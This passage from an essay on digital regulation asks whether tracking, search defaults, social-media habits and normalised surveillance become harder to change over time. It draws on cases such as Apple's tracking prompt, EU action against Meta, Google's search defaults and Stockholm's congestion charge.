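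The three features are also hard to separate, because Bernstein studied a single case in which all of them were present. The second, the lack of a central authority, has since become less true. Most people now reach the internet through a phone whose maker controls what apps can do, so phone makers have the central authority that the web of 2006 lacked, and one of them used it in 2021.

### Apple's tracking prompt

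In June 2020 Apple announced that iPhone apps would have to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. If a user refused, the app could not read the advertising identifier, a number that let companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Apple delayed the prompt to give developers time to prepare, and introduced it in April 2021. Estimates of how many people agreed varied, but most who saw the prompt refused.

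In February 2022 Meta's finance chief estimated that Apple's changes would cost the company about $10 billion that year. Aridor and colleagues (2024) studied online retailers and found that people became about 37 per cent less likely to click on the Meta advertisements that relied most on data from outside Meta's apps. Small retailers that depended on Meta lost sales as a result.

Meta nevertheless kept making money the same way. It invested heavily in systems that could choose and measure advertisements with less data from other companies. Its revenue fell 1 per cent in 2022 and rose 16 per cent in 2023. Other companies looked for ways around the prompt. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared 1,759 apps before and after the change and found about as much tracking software afterwards, although individuals had become harder to follow. A few apps were combining details of a phone's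 settings to create a substitute for the identifier.

In ten months, Apple changed a well-established practice that American regulators had not managed to change in more than twenty years. It could do this because it controlled the iPhone and earned most of its money from selling devices and services, so other companies bore most of the cost. Apple also sells some advertising, and competition authorities suspected that the prompt favoured Apple. In March 2025 the French authority fined Apple €150 million for how it had designed the system, though not for the aim of protecting privacy.

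The episode is good evidence against a strong version of the hardening claim, that nobody can change an established practice at a tolerable cost. It is weaker evidence that a government could have done the same, because Apple did not need to pass a law or defend it in court.

### Meta's advertising choices in Europe

European regulators tried to change Meta's advertising by law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018 and requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent. Facebook did not ask users to agree separately to targeted advertising, arguing that the advertising was part of its contract with them. The campaign group noyb filed complaints on the day the law took effect, but the Irish regulator did not rule against Meta until January 2023, when it fined the company €390 million.

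Meta then changed its legal argument, claiming a "legitimate interest" in targeting advertisements. The EU's highest court rejected this in July 2023, and Norway's regulator temporarily banned the practice. In November 2023 Meta let Europeans choose between accepting targeted advertising and paying at least €9.99 a month for Facebook and Instagram without advertisements.

By then Meta was also subject to the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms. The European Commission objected that users who refused to let Meta combine their data across services were entitled to a less personalised but otherwise equivalent version, and that a paid subscription did not qualify. In November 2024 Meta cut the subscription price to €5.99 and added a free option with less personalised advertisements, some of which users could not skip for several seconds. The Commission fined Meta €200 million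 in April 2025 for the earlier version and continued to press for changes. In December 2025 the Commission announced that Meta would offer users a clearer choice from January 2026, between sharing all the data used for fully personalised advertising and sharing less data for less personalised advertising.

This offer came more than seven and a half years after the data protection law took effect. The two fines totaled €590 million, less than two days of Meta's worldwide revenue in 2024, and Meta could keep selling targeted advertising during most of the dispute. This is what one would expect if an established business model gives its owner both the money and a reason to resist.

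But the delay does not prove that the business model could no longer be changed. Meta built a subscription and a less personalised service within months once it had to, which suggests that technical difficulty was a small part of the problem. Most of the time went on complaints, appeals and disagreements between regulators. A clearer law with faster enforcement might have achieved the same result much sooner, even against a large company.

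### News sites that began to charge

Newspapers changed their model without a regulator ordering them to. Most put their articles online for free in the 1990s and hoped to support themselves with advertising. The New York Times began charging for its columnists in 2005 and gave up two years later. But American newspapers' advertising revenue fell by nearly half between 2006 and 2011, and in March 2011 the Times tried again, with a limit of 20 free articles a month. In 2012 it earned more from its readers, in print and online, than from advertisers. By the end of 2024 it had more than 11 million subscribers, many of whom also paid for games, recipes or sports coverage.

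Few newspapers did as well. Chiou and Tucker (2013), in *Paywalls and the Demand for News*, found that visits to a group of local newspaper sites fell by 51 per cent after the sites began to charge. The Sun, a British tabloid, introduced a paywall in 2013 and removed it in 2015 because it was losing too many readers to free rivals. In 2025 the Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, found that only 18 per cent of people in 20 mostly wealthy countries had paid for online news in the past year.

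Paywalls show that a publication can start charging after a long period of free access, at least if its readers cannot easily find a substitute. But the change may take a lot of pressure. The Times took about fifteen years from the launch of its website to find a model that worked, and it moved when advertising was failing. A social network whose advertising is still highly profitable has no comparable reason to charge. The Times also kept its advertisements, so the paywall added a second source of income and did not replace the first.

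### Does the established model harm users?

A monetisation model can be hard to change and still suit the people who use the product. The best evidence for this comes from a 2017 experiment on a large American search engine, which Sahni and Zhang (2020) analysed in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?* The company randomly divided 3.3 million users into two groups. For two months, one group saw the usual search advertisements. For the other, the company moved some advertisements from the centre of the page to the side, where people were less likely to notice them. According to Kinni (2024), in *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads. (You Might Be Surprised.)*, it moved about 17 per cent of the advertisements meant for the centre.

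People who saw fewer advertisements used the search engine less, the opposite of what we would expect if they disliked the advertisements. The group with the usual advertisements made 2.47 per cent more searches, and the difference continued after the experiment ended. It was larger among people who had previously searched for a competing search engine, who could presumably leave most easily. The company also earned between 4.3 and 14.6 per cent more from the group with more prominent advertisements.

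Sahni and Zhang think the advertisements contained useful information that the ordinary results missed. Search engines rank a website partly by how many other sites link to it, which puts new sites at a disadvantage. Advertising lets their owners pay to be seen. The newest tenth of websites received 10 per cent more visits from the group shown more prominent advertisements. The effect on searches was greater where the ordinary results were repetitive or had attracted few clicks in the past.

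The experiment is a serious challenge to the assumption that advertising is only something users put up with in exchange for a free service. A rule that reduced advertising could make a search engine worse for its users. But the company moved only some of the advertisements, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of removing them all. The analysis also left out frequent users, because a coding error had spoiled their random assignment. A search advertisement can be useful without any record of the other websites someone has visited, because it responds to what they have just typed. Both groups saw targeted search advertisements, so the experiment did not test whether people would be better off without tracking.

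Greater use is also an uncertain measure of benefit. It is a reasonable measure for a search engine, which people usually open for a purpose, but would be a poor one for a product that people use more than they would like.

Another experiment produced the opposite result. Moshary, in *Does Sponsored Search Advertising Augment Organic Search?*, studied a shopping platform that hid all its sponsored search results from 3 per cent of visitors. The advertisements had been reducing the total number of purchases, but they were still profitable because advertisers paid the platform more than it lost in commission. A firm in this position has good reason to keep its advertisements even though they make shoppers less likely to buy anything.

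## User habits, defaults and the cost of switching

The second premise of the case for early rules is that habit and switching costs keep people using the same products. Long use alone cannot confirm this, because satisfied users behave in much the same way as those who stay out of habit or because switching is hard. Someone who has used the same search engine for fifteen years may think it is the best one, or may never have thought about it because it came with their phone.

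Regulators need to tell apart the reasons users stay with a product, because each calls for a different rule. One reason is the default, the option a user gets without choosing.

| Why the user stays | Example | Rule that might help |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | She has tried the rivals and likes this product best | None, since moving her would make her worse off |
| Habit | He opens the app without deciding to | Time limits, or restrictions on features that encourage compulsive use |
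| Inattention | She has never looked at the settings | A different default, or a screen that asks her to choose |
| Switching costs | He keeps ten years of photographs there | A right to move his data to another service |
| Other people stay | All her friends use it | A rule that covers everyone at once, or one that makes rival services exchange messages |

A rule meant to help users switch services may achieve nothing if it addresses the wrong reason for staying. For example, a right to move photographs to another service is little use to someone who stays because their friends are there.

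### Paying people to try Bing

Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's web searches. To find out why, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment with American desktop users in 2024, reported in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026). Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. About 96 per cent of the 1,461 people in the final sample mainly used Google at the start.

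In one experiment, researchers asked one group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. This dealt with inattention and removed most of the effort of switching. Yet Microsoft Bing's share of the group's searches rose only from 0.7 to 1.9 per cent.

The researchers offered another group money to use Bing for two weeks. An offer of $1 raised Bing's share to 31 per cent during that time, while $25 raised it only to 74 per cent. Many people therefore barely cared which search engine they used, while others cared a lot. When the payments ended, the researchers asked the group to choose again. A third of those who had switched for $10 kept Bing.

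A third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change it back. Two months later, people who had taken the offer still used Bing for 46 per cent of their searches. Of those who had stayed with Bing, 42 per cent said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort, and 38 per cent said they wanted to keep it.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that about a third of users never pay attention to which search engine they have, and that switching costs less than a cent. They also found that many Google users underestimated Bing. For some participants, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. These participants rated the relevance of Bing's links only slightly lower than they had before trying it, so they had apparently expected results almost that bad. Among those who chose to keep Bing after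 being paid to use it for two weeks, 66 per cent said it was better than they had expected. A sincere preference for Google can therefore rest on never having tried anything else. But 57 per cent also said they had got used to Bing, which suggests that a new habit can form within two weeks.

The researchers then used their results to predict how several remedies would change the American desktop market. The last column of the table shows their estimates of how much better or worse off the average user would be.

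| Remedy | Google's share | Gain or loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | – |
| Choice screen in Google's Chrome browser | 87.6% | +$0.07 |
| Bing as the default in every browser | 50.1% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 74.1% | +$0.06 |
| Google shares its search data with Bing | 88.9% | +$0.01 |

A choice screen moves few people to Bing because most pick the search engine they already know. Making Bing the default moves far more, but it leaves inattentive users with Bing when they would much rather have Google. Combining the two, so that people try Bing before they choose, avoids both problems. Even if everyone paid attention, knew how good both search engines were and could switch without effort, Google would keep about 76 per cent of the market. Most of its lead therefore seems to come from real preference.

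These are forecasts, and nobody has tried the combined remedy in a real market. The estimate for data sharing is the least certain, because it depends on strong assumptions about how much Bing's results would improve with extra data. The participants also take surveys for money and may be unusually willing to change search engine for $10.

Choice screens can even help the market leader. When the researchers asked Bing users to choose a search engine, Google's share of their searches rose from about 4 per cent to 18 per cent. Most of these people used Microsoft's Edge browser, where Bing is the default. Hovenkamp (2024), in *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults*, argues on theoretical grounds that defaults usually harm consumers when a dominant firm holds most of them, but that a few defaults held by smaller rivals can encourage competition. On this argument, a ban on all defaults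 would also remove those that encourage competition.

The experiment also left out phones, where changing a default may take more effort. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a study that should help fill this gap. It has fifteen conditions on desktop computers and iPhones, including one choice screen that lists Google last and another that omits it. The researchers planned to check later whether people had kept their new search engine. As of September 2025, they were still collecting data.

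### Choice screens in Europe, Russia and Turkey

Governments have tried some of these remedies on phones. In July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion, partly because it made manufacturers install its search app and browser if they wanted its app store. Google responded with a choice screen. From March 2020, people setting up a new Android phone or tablet in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway had to choose between Google and three other search engines. Google auctioned the other three places, and the winners paid it each time someone chose them. Rivals complained, and in September 2021 Google made the places free and increased the number to as many as twelve.

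*Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) estimates that the European intervention reduced Google's share of mobile searches by less than one percentage point. Interventions in Russia and Turkey each reduced it by more than ten points.

An earlier version of the study, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023), explains how the three interventions differed. In Russia, the choice screen appeared in 2017 on new phones and, through a software update, on phones people already owned. It always offered Yandex, a Russian search engine that already had about 31 per cent of the country's mobile searches. In the EEA, most people did not see the screen until they bought a new phone, and the auction sometimes excluded Google's strongest local rival. Across the three regions, search engines generally gained more on phones where more people already used them on desktop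 computers, presumably because users recognised the name.

Turkey's competition authority made Google drop the contract terms that guaranteed its place as the default search engine, but did not require a choice screen. Yandex then negotiated with phone manufacturers to improve its position. Its average share of mobile searches rose from about 3 per cent in the 18 months before the change to 12 per cent in the 18 months after it. The contract change may not explain the whole increase, because Google also withdrew its shopping comparison service from Turkey after a separate investigation.

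The Russian result suggests that a choice screen works best while a strong rival still exists, which would be a reason to act before one firm takes the whole market. The Turkish result makes this less certain. Google had about 97 per cent of mobile searches there but lost a tenth of the market, because a company that was strong in a neighbouring market was ready to invest. A late rule can evidently work if a competitor can take advantage of it.

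Regulators are still working on these choices despite the weak European result. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority opened a consultation, *User Choice Conduct Requirement* (2026), on how Google should let people choose a search engine.

### The American case against Google

The US Justice Department sued Google over its search defaults in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. The company was spending about $26 billion a year to be the default search engine on other companies' browsers and phones. It had been the default on the iPhone since the phone went on sale in 2007.

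Mehta announced remedies in September 2025. As Kandula and colleagues explain, he let Google keep paying for default positions but limited the agreements to one year, and he required it to share some search data with "qualified competitors". He also banned exclusive contracts, but he refused to make Google sell Chrome or offer a choice screen. One reason he did not ban the payments was that a ban would harm the companies that had come to depend on them, as publishers had come to depend on third-party cookies. Mozilla, for example, depends on Google's money to develop Firefox.

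The search experiment suggests that these remedies will move few people from Google to Bing, since sharing data had almost no effect in the researchers' forecasts and Google can still buy defaults. Banning Google from paying for defaults might have moved many more. But if Bing had then bought those defaults, as the researchers think likely, the ban would also have left many people with a search engine they liked less.

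Mehta also considered competition from AI companies. At the first trial, in 2023, no witness had described generative AI as a near-term threat to search engines. It was a central subject at the 2025 hearing on remedies, and Mehta wrote that its emergence had "changed the course of this case". He thought that AI companies had the money and technology to compete with Google, and treated this as a reason for caution about more drastic remedies. He also applied the ban on exclusive contracts to Google's Gemini chatbot app, to prevent Google from securing a lead in chatbots the way it had in search. The order therefore came late for search engines but fairly early for chatbots, a market in which Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) also expect a struggle over defaults.

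Google appealed in January 2026. In August, the advocacy group Public Knowledge filed a brief urging the court to reject the appeal, according to MLex's *Google's search defaults cut off path rivals needed to grow* (2026). Nearly six years after the government sued, the courts had not made a final decision on what Google must do.

### Habit and self-control

Many people say they use social media too much, but few say this about web search. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures how far habit and weak self-control explain social media use. It defines a habit as use today increasing the desire for use later, and a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. A habit can be harmless without a self-control problem, as when someone grows to enjoy reading a newspaper.

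In 2020 about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their phone use. Researchers paid a randomly chosen group of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers over three weeks. This group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments ended, it still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. Cutting down had made it easier to use the apps less later, as one would expect of a habit, but most of the effect soon wore off.

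Participants predicted quite accurately that using the apps less would reduce their later use, but they hardly acted on this. They learned of the payments three weeks in advance, so those who wanted to earn more could have started weakening the habit early. Their response was at most about 12 per cent of what the researchers' model predicts for someone who takes full account of the habit. This modestly supports regulating before habits form, because it suggests that people may not protect themselves even when they understand what is happening.

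The researchers also let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits that most members could not immediately override. Although nobody paid them to set limits, 78 per cent chose ones strict enough to restrict their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use in the group fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which is hard to explain unless they expected to break their own resolutions.

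The researchers estimate that self-control problems, which habit makes worse, account for 31 per cent of the time participants spent on these apps, or 48 minutes a day. This figure comes from a model and depends on its assumptions. In a later summary, *Digital addiction* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that these problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A strict limit for everyone would therefore restrict many people who have little need of it.

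People can overuse a product and still be better off with it. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of the self-control problems behind overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States. Estimates of the value users get from a single social media platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

The researchers suggest that regulators could require better time limits and regular prompts to set them. Most phones already offer limits, but they are hard to find and users can usually override them at once. A delay of a few minutes might work better, because temptation may pass while the user waits. Restricting the features that make an app hard to stop using is more difficult, because a regulator would have to distinguish features that people regret using from those they enjoy.

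The participants were all adult volunteers, and the experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic. The researchers guided people through setting their limits, so a rule that only required apps to offer limits would probably have less effect. They did not compare new users with people who had used the apps for years, so the experiment cannot show whether a habit becomes harder to break the longer someone has had it.

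### When everyone else stays

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes a "product market trap", in which people feel pressure to use a product because others do, although many of them would prefer a world without it. This can happen even to people with perfect self-control.

The first version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023) reports an experiment on TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students. The experiment offered students real money to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and varied what would happen to other students' accounts. TikTok users wanted an average of $59 to leave while everyone else stayed, but would pay an average of $28 for the other students to leave along with them. For Instagram, the amounts were $47 and $10.

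Figures like the $59 are the usual measure of a product's value. They make TikTok look good for its users, because each would need a substantial payment to give it up. But part of that payment compensates them for missing what their friends are doing, and this loss would disappear if their friends left too. After accounting for this, the published version of the study (2025) found that both platforms reduced the students' welfare on average.

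This seriously challenges the view that people who dislike a platform can simply leave. Data portability and time limits would not help these students much, because they want their friends to leave too. But college students may care more than most people about what their friends are doing, and a four-week break is a poor test of a world without TikTok, where another app might replace it.

Allcott and colleagues describe Wait Until 8th, an American campaign in which parents promise not to give their children smartphones before the end of eighth grade, when most are about 14. The promise takes effect only when at least ten families in the same grade at the same school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a phone. The campaign asks parents to sign before their children have phones, so no child has to give one up.

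### Which ties grow stronger with time

None of these researchers compared an early rule with a late one, but their results suggest that some of the ties between users and a product depend on timing more than others. Inattention can keep people with a default from the first day, and a two-day change still moved many people who were used to Google. After people cut down on social media, much of their habit faded within weeks. A late rule might work nearly as well as an early one for ties like these.

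The pull of other users is more likely to grow as a product spreads. It can also become strong quickly. TikTok had been in the American market for only about five years when researchers found students who felt trapped by it. Switching costs should also grow when people store more in a product each year, as with a chatbot that remembers their conversations. The search experiment provides little evidence about this, because most people would lose almost nothing by leaving a search engine.

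Delay may also affect competitors more than it affects users' habits. The Russian choice screen offered people a rival that many of them already used, while the European one often offered rivals they barely knew. If regulators wait until well-known rivals have disappeared, users will have little to switch to, even if their habits are weak.

A direct test would compare similar countries that adopted the same rule at different stages of a product's spread. Russia, Turkey and the EEA do not provide one, because they acted within about three years of each other and used different rules.

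## When a practice comes to seem normal

A late rule may also fail because the public has come to see the practice as ordinary. This normalisation is the third premise of the case for early rules.

Normalisation, in which people come to accept a practice simply because it is common, is easy to confuse with habit, resignation and learning. Suppose most houses on a street acquire doorbell cameras that film the pavement. One resident used to cross the road to avoid them and now walks past out of habit, without thinking. Another still dislikes the cameras but is resigned to them because she believes complaining is useless. A third changes her mind after learning that the cameras delete their recordings after a day. Only the fourth, who has come to think the cameras are fine simply because so many houses have one, has normalised them. All four walk past and say nothing, but the resigned resident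 would still vote for a rule to regulate the cameras.

Web tracking shows that people can easily seem to accept a practice when they are only resigned to it. Few people did much about tracking for about 25 years, yet most iPhone users refused tracking by apps once Apple's prompt let them choose. They gave up nothing by refusing, so this does not prove that they would support a law. But it suggests that long exposure had not persuaded them that tracking was acceptable.

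### Small intrusions and the courts

Some privacy scholars argue that American law helps to normalise surveillance, because judges and legislators let small intrusions pass. They call these intrusions "privacy nicks", meaning uses of technology that expose people a little more than before but carry little immediate risk. A summer camp, for example, may use facial recognition to find each child in the day's photographs and send the pictures to the right parents. Little seems to change, because the staff were already watching the children. But parents who get used to the software at camp may see no reason to object when a school proposes it.

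Larger intrusions do cause alarm. In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI had collected about three billion photographs from the internet and was offering police a tool that used them to identify people. Facebook and Twitter told the company to stop, and Canada's privacy commissioner called its activities illegal. Small intrusions rarely provoke this response. American courts usually look for a concrete harm to a particular person, and they often assume that people who go out in public or click "I agree" have given up their right to object. They also judge each act separately, so nobody is held responsible for the combined effect of many cameras.

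Since *Katz v. United States*, a 1967 case about a bugged telephone booth, judges have decided what privacy to protect by asking whether a person had a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If small intrusions lower people's expectations, they also lower legal protection, and the next intrusion starts from that lower level. The legal scholar Anthony Amsterdam pointed out in 1974 that if the law depended on what people actually expected, a government could reduce their privacy just by announcing on television every half hour that it was watching everyone.

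Living with surveillance could plausibly make people approve of more of it, but the evidence is thin. The psychologist Adam Bear and the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that what people consider a normal amount of something, such as television watched in a day, depends on both what they think is average and what they think is ideal. A practice may therefore seem more normal just because it has become more common. A proper test of the effect of surveillance would follow the same people for years, and the scholars who write about privacy nicks acknowledge that this research is still needed. Surveillance can also grow without any change in attitudes. Once a town has paid for street cameras, adding facial recognition is cheap, and councillors may agree to it for that reason even if they feel no more comfortable with it than before.

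### Restoring an earlier balance

Courts sometimes counter this tendency. In *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) argues that American judges try to keep the balance between the police and the public roughly constant when they apply the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's ban on unreasonable searches. When a new tool makes evidence much easier for the police to obtain, the Supreme Court often tightens the rules, and when technology helps criminals, it generally loosens them. Cars let suspects drive away with evidence, so police may search a car without the warrant they would need for a house. Thermal cameras let police detect heat inside a house from the street, so in 2001 the Court required a warrant to use them that way.

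In *An Original Take on Originalism*, Slobogin (2011) objects that this theory does not easily explain many of the Court's decisions. Later rulings fit it better. The Court decided in 2014 that police need a warrant to search an arrested person's phone, and in 2018 that they generally need one to get records of where a phone has been. Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment* reports Kerr's view that adjusting the balance in this way is now the Court's "adopted methodology".

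A judge who asks what people currently expect will protect less as their expectations fall. Asking how much power the police had before a technology arrived avoids this, because that baseline stays the same however used to the technology people become. The thermal camera ruling mixed the two approaches. It required a warrant at least while such devices were "not in general public use". Within ten years, as Kerr notes, people could buy an infrared thermometer for about $50, and it was no longer clear that the police needed a warrant.

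This kind of adjustment does little for the users of digital products. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it gives courts no general power to restore the balance between a person and an advertising company. That is mostly a job for legislators, who answer to voters whose expectations may already have changed.

### Laws that contradict norms

Bernstein notes in an account of web tracking that laws work less well when they contradict established norms. Most people obey most laws without being watched, because they agree with the law or see others obeying it. A law against something ordinary has neither advantage, so people break it without shame, their neighbours do not report them, and juries hesitate to punish someone for what the jurors do themselves. The United States met these difficulties when it banned the sale of alcohol in 1920. Drinking fell at first, but many people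 broke the ban, and the country repealed it in 1933.

This is less of a problem for many rules on digital products. Prohibition needed millions of drinkers and sellers to cooperate, whereas a ban on using private messages to target advertising would bind a limited number of companies and require nothing of their users. Public opinion would matter mainly because it affects whether legislators pass the ban and keep it.

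### Technologies that change people's values

If most people approve of a practice after twenty years, its early critics may have been wrong, or the practice may have changed what people value. This makes the control dilemma worse, because regulators who do not yet know a technology's effects also cannot be sure which effects will count as harm. They may forbid something that later generations would be glad to have. But if they wait to see what later generations think, the technology will have helped shape the opinions people use to judge it.

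Critics of the contraceptive pill warned that it would separate sex from having children. It did, and many people now value it for that reason. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, was born in 1978, some people called it a miracle and others were horrified, but the procedure is now routine. Supporters of new technologies cite such cases to argue that today's objections will fade. Opponents often predict the same change but call it corruption, because people who have got used to one step may take another that they would have refused at the start. Both sides expect people to come to accept the technology, but that does not show whether people will be right to accept it.

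In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) tried to observe such a change while it was happening. They studied online discussions of Google Glass, a wearable computer with a camera and a small display, to see how people found new meanings in privacy. They call this "morality in the making" and propose it as the basis for a modest kind of forecasting. A regulator could use this method early, because people start arguing about a product as soon as they hear of it. But people who comment online don't represent the public as a whole, and few of them can have lived with Glass for long.

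Google offered Glass to the American public in April 2014 for $1,500. Fortune (2014) pointed out that people in front of the camera had no legal or political way to opt out. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers the following January. When Snap later announced Spectacles, sunglasses with a built-in camera, an article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, predicted much less concern. It left open whether people had good moral reasons to be less concerned or were just growing more comfortable with being monitored. Spectacles recorded only short clips and showed a light while recording, which is a good reason to worry less. But Meta and Ray-Ban's camera glasses have since sold in the millions, although they can do much of what people disliked about Glass.

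### Portable cameras

Photography is an older example with a clearer outcome. In 1888 Kodak introduced a portable camera for amateurs at $25, and by 1900 it was selling one for $1. People could now photograph strangers without asking them to pose. Gasser explains in *Futuring Digital Privacy* that this "instantaneous photography", together with sensational newspapers, largely prompted *The Right to Privacy*, an influential article that the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published in 1890. Today people photograph each other constantly, and hardly anyone thinks governments should have banned amateur cameras.

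Much of this change looks like learning. People found that most snapshots were harmless, and they treasured the ones of their own families. But the law had also removed one of the worst uses of photography. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a young woman whose portrait a flour company had used in advertisements without her consent. The decision caused an outcry, and the next year the state legislature banned using people's names or pictures in advertising without their written consent, while leaving people free to take photographs.

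People also lost the confidence that they could walk through a city without a stranger recording them, and someone who has never had that confidence is unlikely to miss it. The loss became more serious when software could identify people in strangers' photographs. Accepting cameras in 1910 may have been reasonable even though it left later generations more exposed.

To judge whether acceptance was a correction or a loss, it helps to ask whether people knew about the practice, could refuse it, and would endorse the change on reflection.

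| Practice | Did people know? | Could they refuse? | Would they endorse it on reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshots in the street | Usually, since most cameras were visible | Not easily | Probably, for family and holiday pictures |
| Using a stranger's portrait in an advertisement | Often only afterwards | Not in New York before 1903 | Unlikely |
| Tracking across websites | Rarely in the early years | Only by giving up many sites | Doubtful, since most iPhone users refused app tracking |
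| Camera glasses | Wearers know, but bystanders may not | Bystanders mostly cannot | Too early to tell |

It is harder to test whether people approve of a practice on reflection than whether they knew about it and could refuse it. People reflect with their current values, which the practice may have shaped. Someone who grew up among cameras may sincerely approve of them because they have never lived without them. Whether people knew about a practice at the time and could refuse it does not depend on current opinion. If they neither knew about it nor could refuse it, their later acceptance is poor evidence that it was harmless.

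### Stockholm's congestion charge

Stockholm's disputed congestion charge provides some of the best evidence that opinion follows the status quo. In January 2006 the city began charging drivers to enter or leave its centre. The mayor had promised not to introduce charges, but the small Green party had demanded a trial in return for supporting the national government. The city suspended the charges before a referendum that September, in which 53 per cent voted to keep them, and they returned permanently in 2007. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote.

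| Year of survey | Stage | Would vote for the charges, leaving out the undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Before the trial | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | During the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | After the charges returned | 65% |
| 2010 | Charges established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charges established | 68% |

Traffic into and out of the centre fell by about a fifth, but seeing the charges work does not seem to fully explain the rise in support. Beliefs about the effect on congestion changed much less than support did, and by 2010 they were back near their 2004 level. Even among people who thought the charges had no effect, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Among drivers who often paid, support rose from 15 to 53 per cent. Many people did not remember changing their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of those surveyed supported the charges and said they had become more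 positive that year, but in the 2007 survey only 13 per cent said they had become more positive during 2006.

Eliasson considers several explanations. Drivers may have found the charges less troublesome than they had feared. The referendum gave the charges democratic legitimacy, and a decision to spend the revenue on a new road reassured motorists. Status quo bias could also explain why people first resisted the charges and then resisted abolishing them. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2014), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed people in Gothenburg before and after the city introduced charges in 2013, and concluded that status quo bias was the main reason support rose.

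People do not always come to accept a rule. A year after Gothenburg introduced congestion charges, opinion was still evenly divided, according to KTH, a technical university in Stockholm. A majority voted against the charges in an advisory referendum in 2014, though the city kept them. Lyon tried congestion pricing in 1997 and soon gave it up because the public disliked it. Nobody knows what people would have thought of the abandoned charges ten years later, so the surviving schemes probably make acceptance look more reliable than it is.

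### How rules become normal

Stockholm's experience weakens the third premise in one respect. Drivers were used to entering the city centre for free, and two-thirds of those with an opinion opposed the charges just before they began, yet within months a small majority supported them. People can therefore come to accept a rule that disrupts a long-established practice. The hard part was introducing the charges, which took an unusual political bargain and a broken promise. Normalisation may deter politicians from proposing a late rule more than it keeps the public from accepting one.

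An early rule can benefit from the same bias. If the law had always forbidden messaging apps to use private messages for advertising, a proposal to allow it would seem radical. Politicians can also extend a rule once people are used to it. According to *The Swedish Congestion Charges*, Stockholm's peak charge rose by 75 per cent in January 2016, when the system was also extended to a bypass.

But people can get used to a bad rule as easily as a good one, and legal precedent can make a bad rule even harder to change. In 1928 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Olmstead v. United States* that the Fourth Amendment did not stop police from tapping telephone lines without a warrant. The Court corrected this 39 years later, in *Katz*. Kerr thinks it would probably have reached the right answer sooner if it had not ruled in 1928, and he advises judges to wait until a new technology and its uses have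 settled. But he prefers that legislators act while a technology is changing, because they can adapt their rules more easily than courts can, and one of his objections to early court rulings is that they discourage Congress from acting.

Later approval cannot prove that a rule was right or that a practice was harmless. Eliasson asks whether it is ethical to advise politicians to impose a policy that voters oppose because the voters will like it afterwards, and worries that this reasoning could justify all sorts of paternalism. Stockholm partly answered that worry by giving its voters an unusually good chance to judge the charges, since they had lived with them for months, and then without them again, before they voted.

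## Deciding before the effects are known

Legislators who write an early rule for a digital product usually have to decide before anyone has experienced the rule's effects, whereas voters in Stockholm could try the congestion charge before they judged it. The fourth premise of the case for early rules is that legislators can still know enough to choose a useful rule. The fifth is that waiting does more harm than a mistaken early rule.

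### What people can foresee

Even the people who sell a new product can badly misjudge how others will use it. In *Gardez le contact!*, a study of American telephone advertising, the sociologist Claude Fischer (1990) explains that promoters saw the telephone as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed people would use it the same way. Fischer told WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator* that for about half a century, telephone directories carried notices urging customers to keep their calls short. In 1909 a phone company manager found that 30 per cent of calls were "idle gossip" and lasted seven and a half minutes on average. He disapproved, according to Smithsonian Magazine, but phone companies eventually realised they could make more money from sociable customers than from business.

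A regulator who accepted the telephone industry's early forecast might have limited the length of calls to keep the lines free for business. That rule would have suppressed what many people came to value most about the telephone. Bernstein reports that opponents of early intervention mainly fear this kind of mistake, and that when the internet was new, many lawyers and industry leaders advised governments to wait and see.

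Sergey Brin and Larry Page made a better forecast in 1998, when Google was still a research project at Stanford University. In an appendix to *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, the paper that introduced Google, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". For example, their own engine's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A company that sold phone advertisements would have had trouble defending that result to its advertisers.

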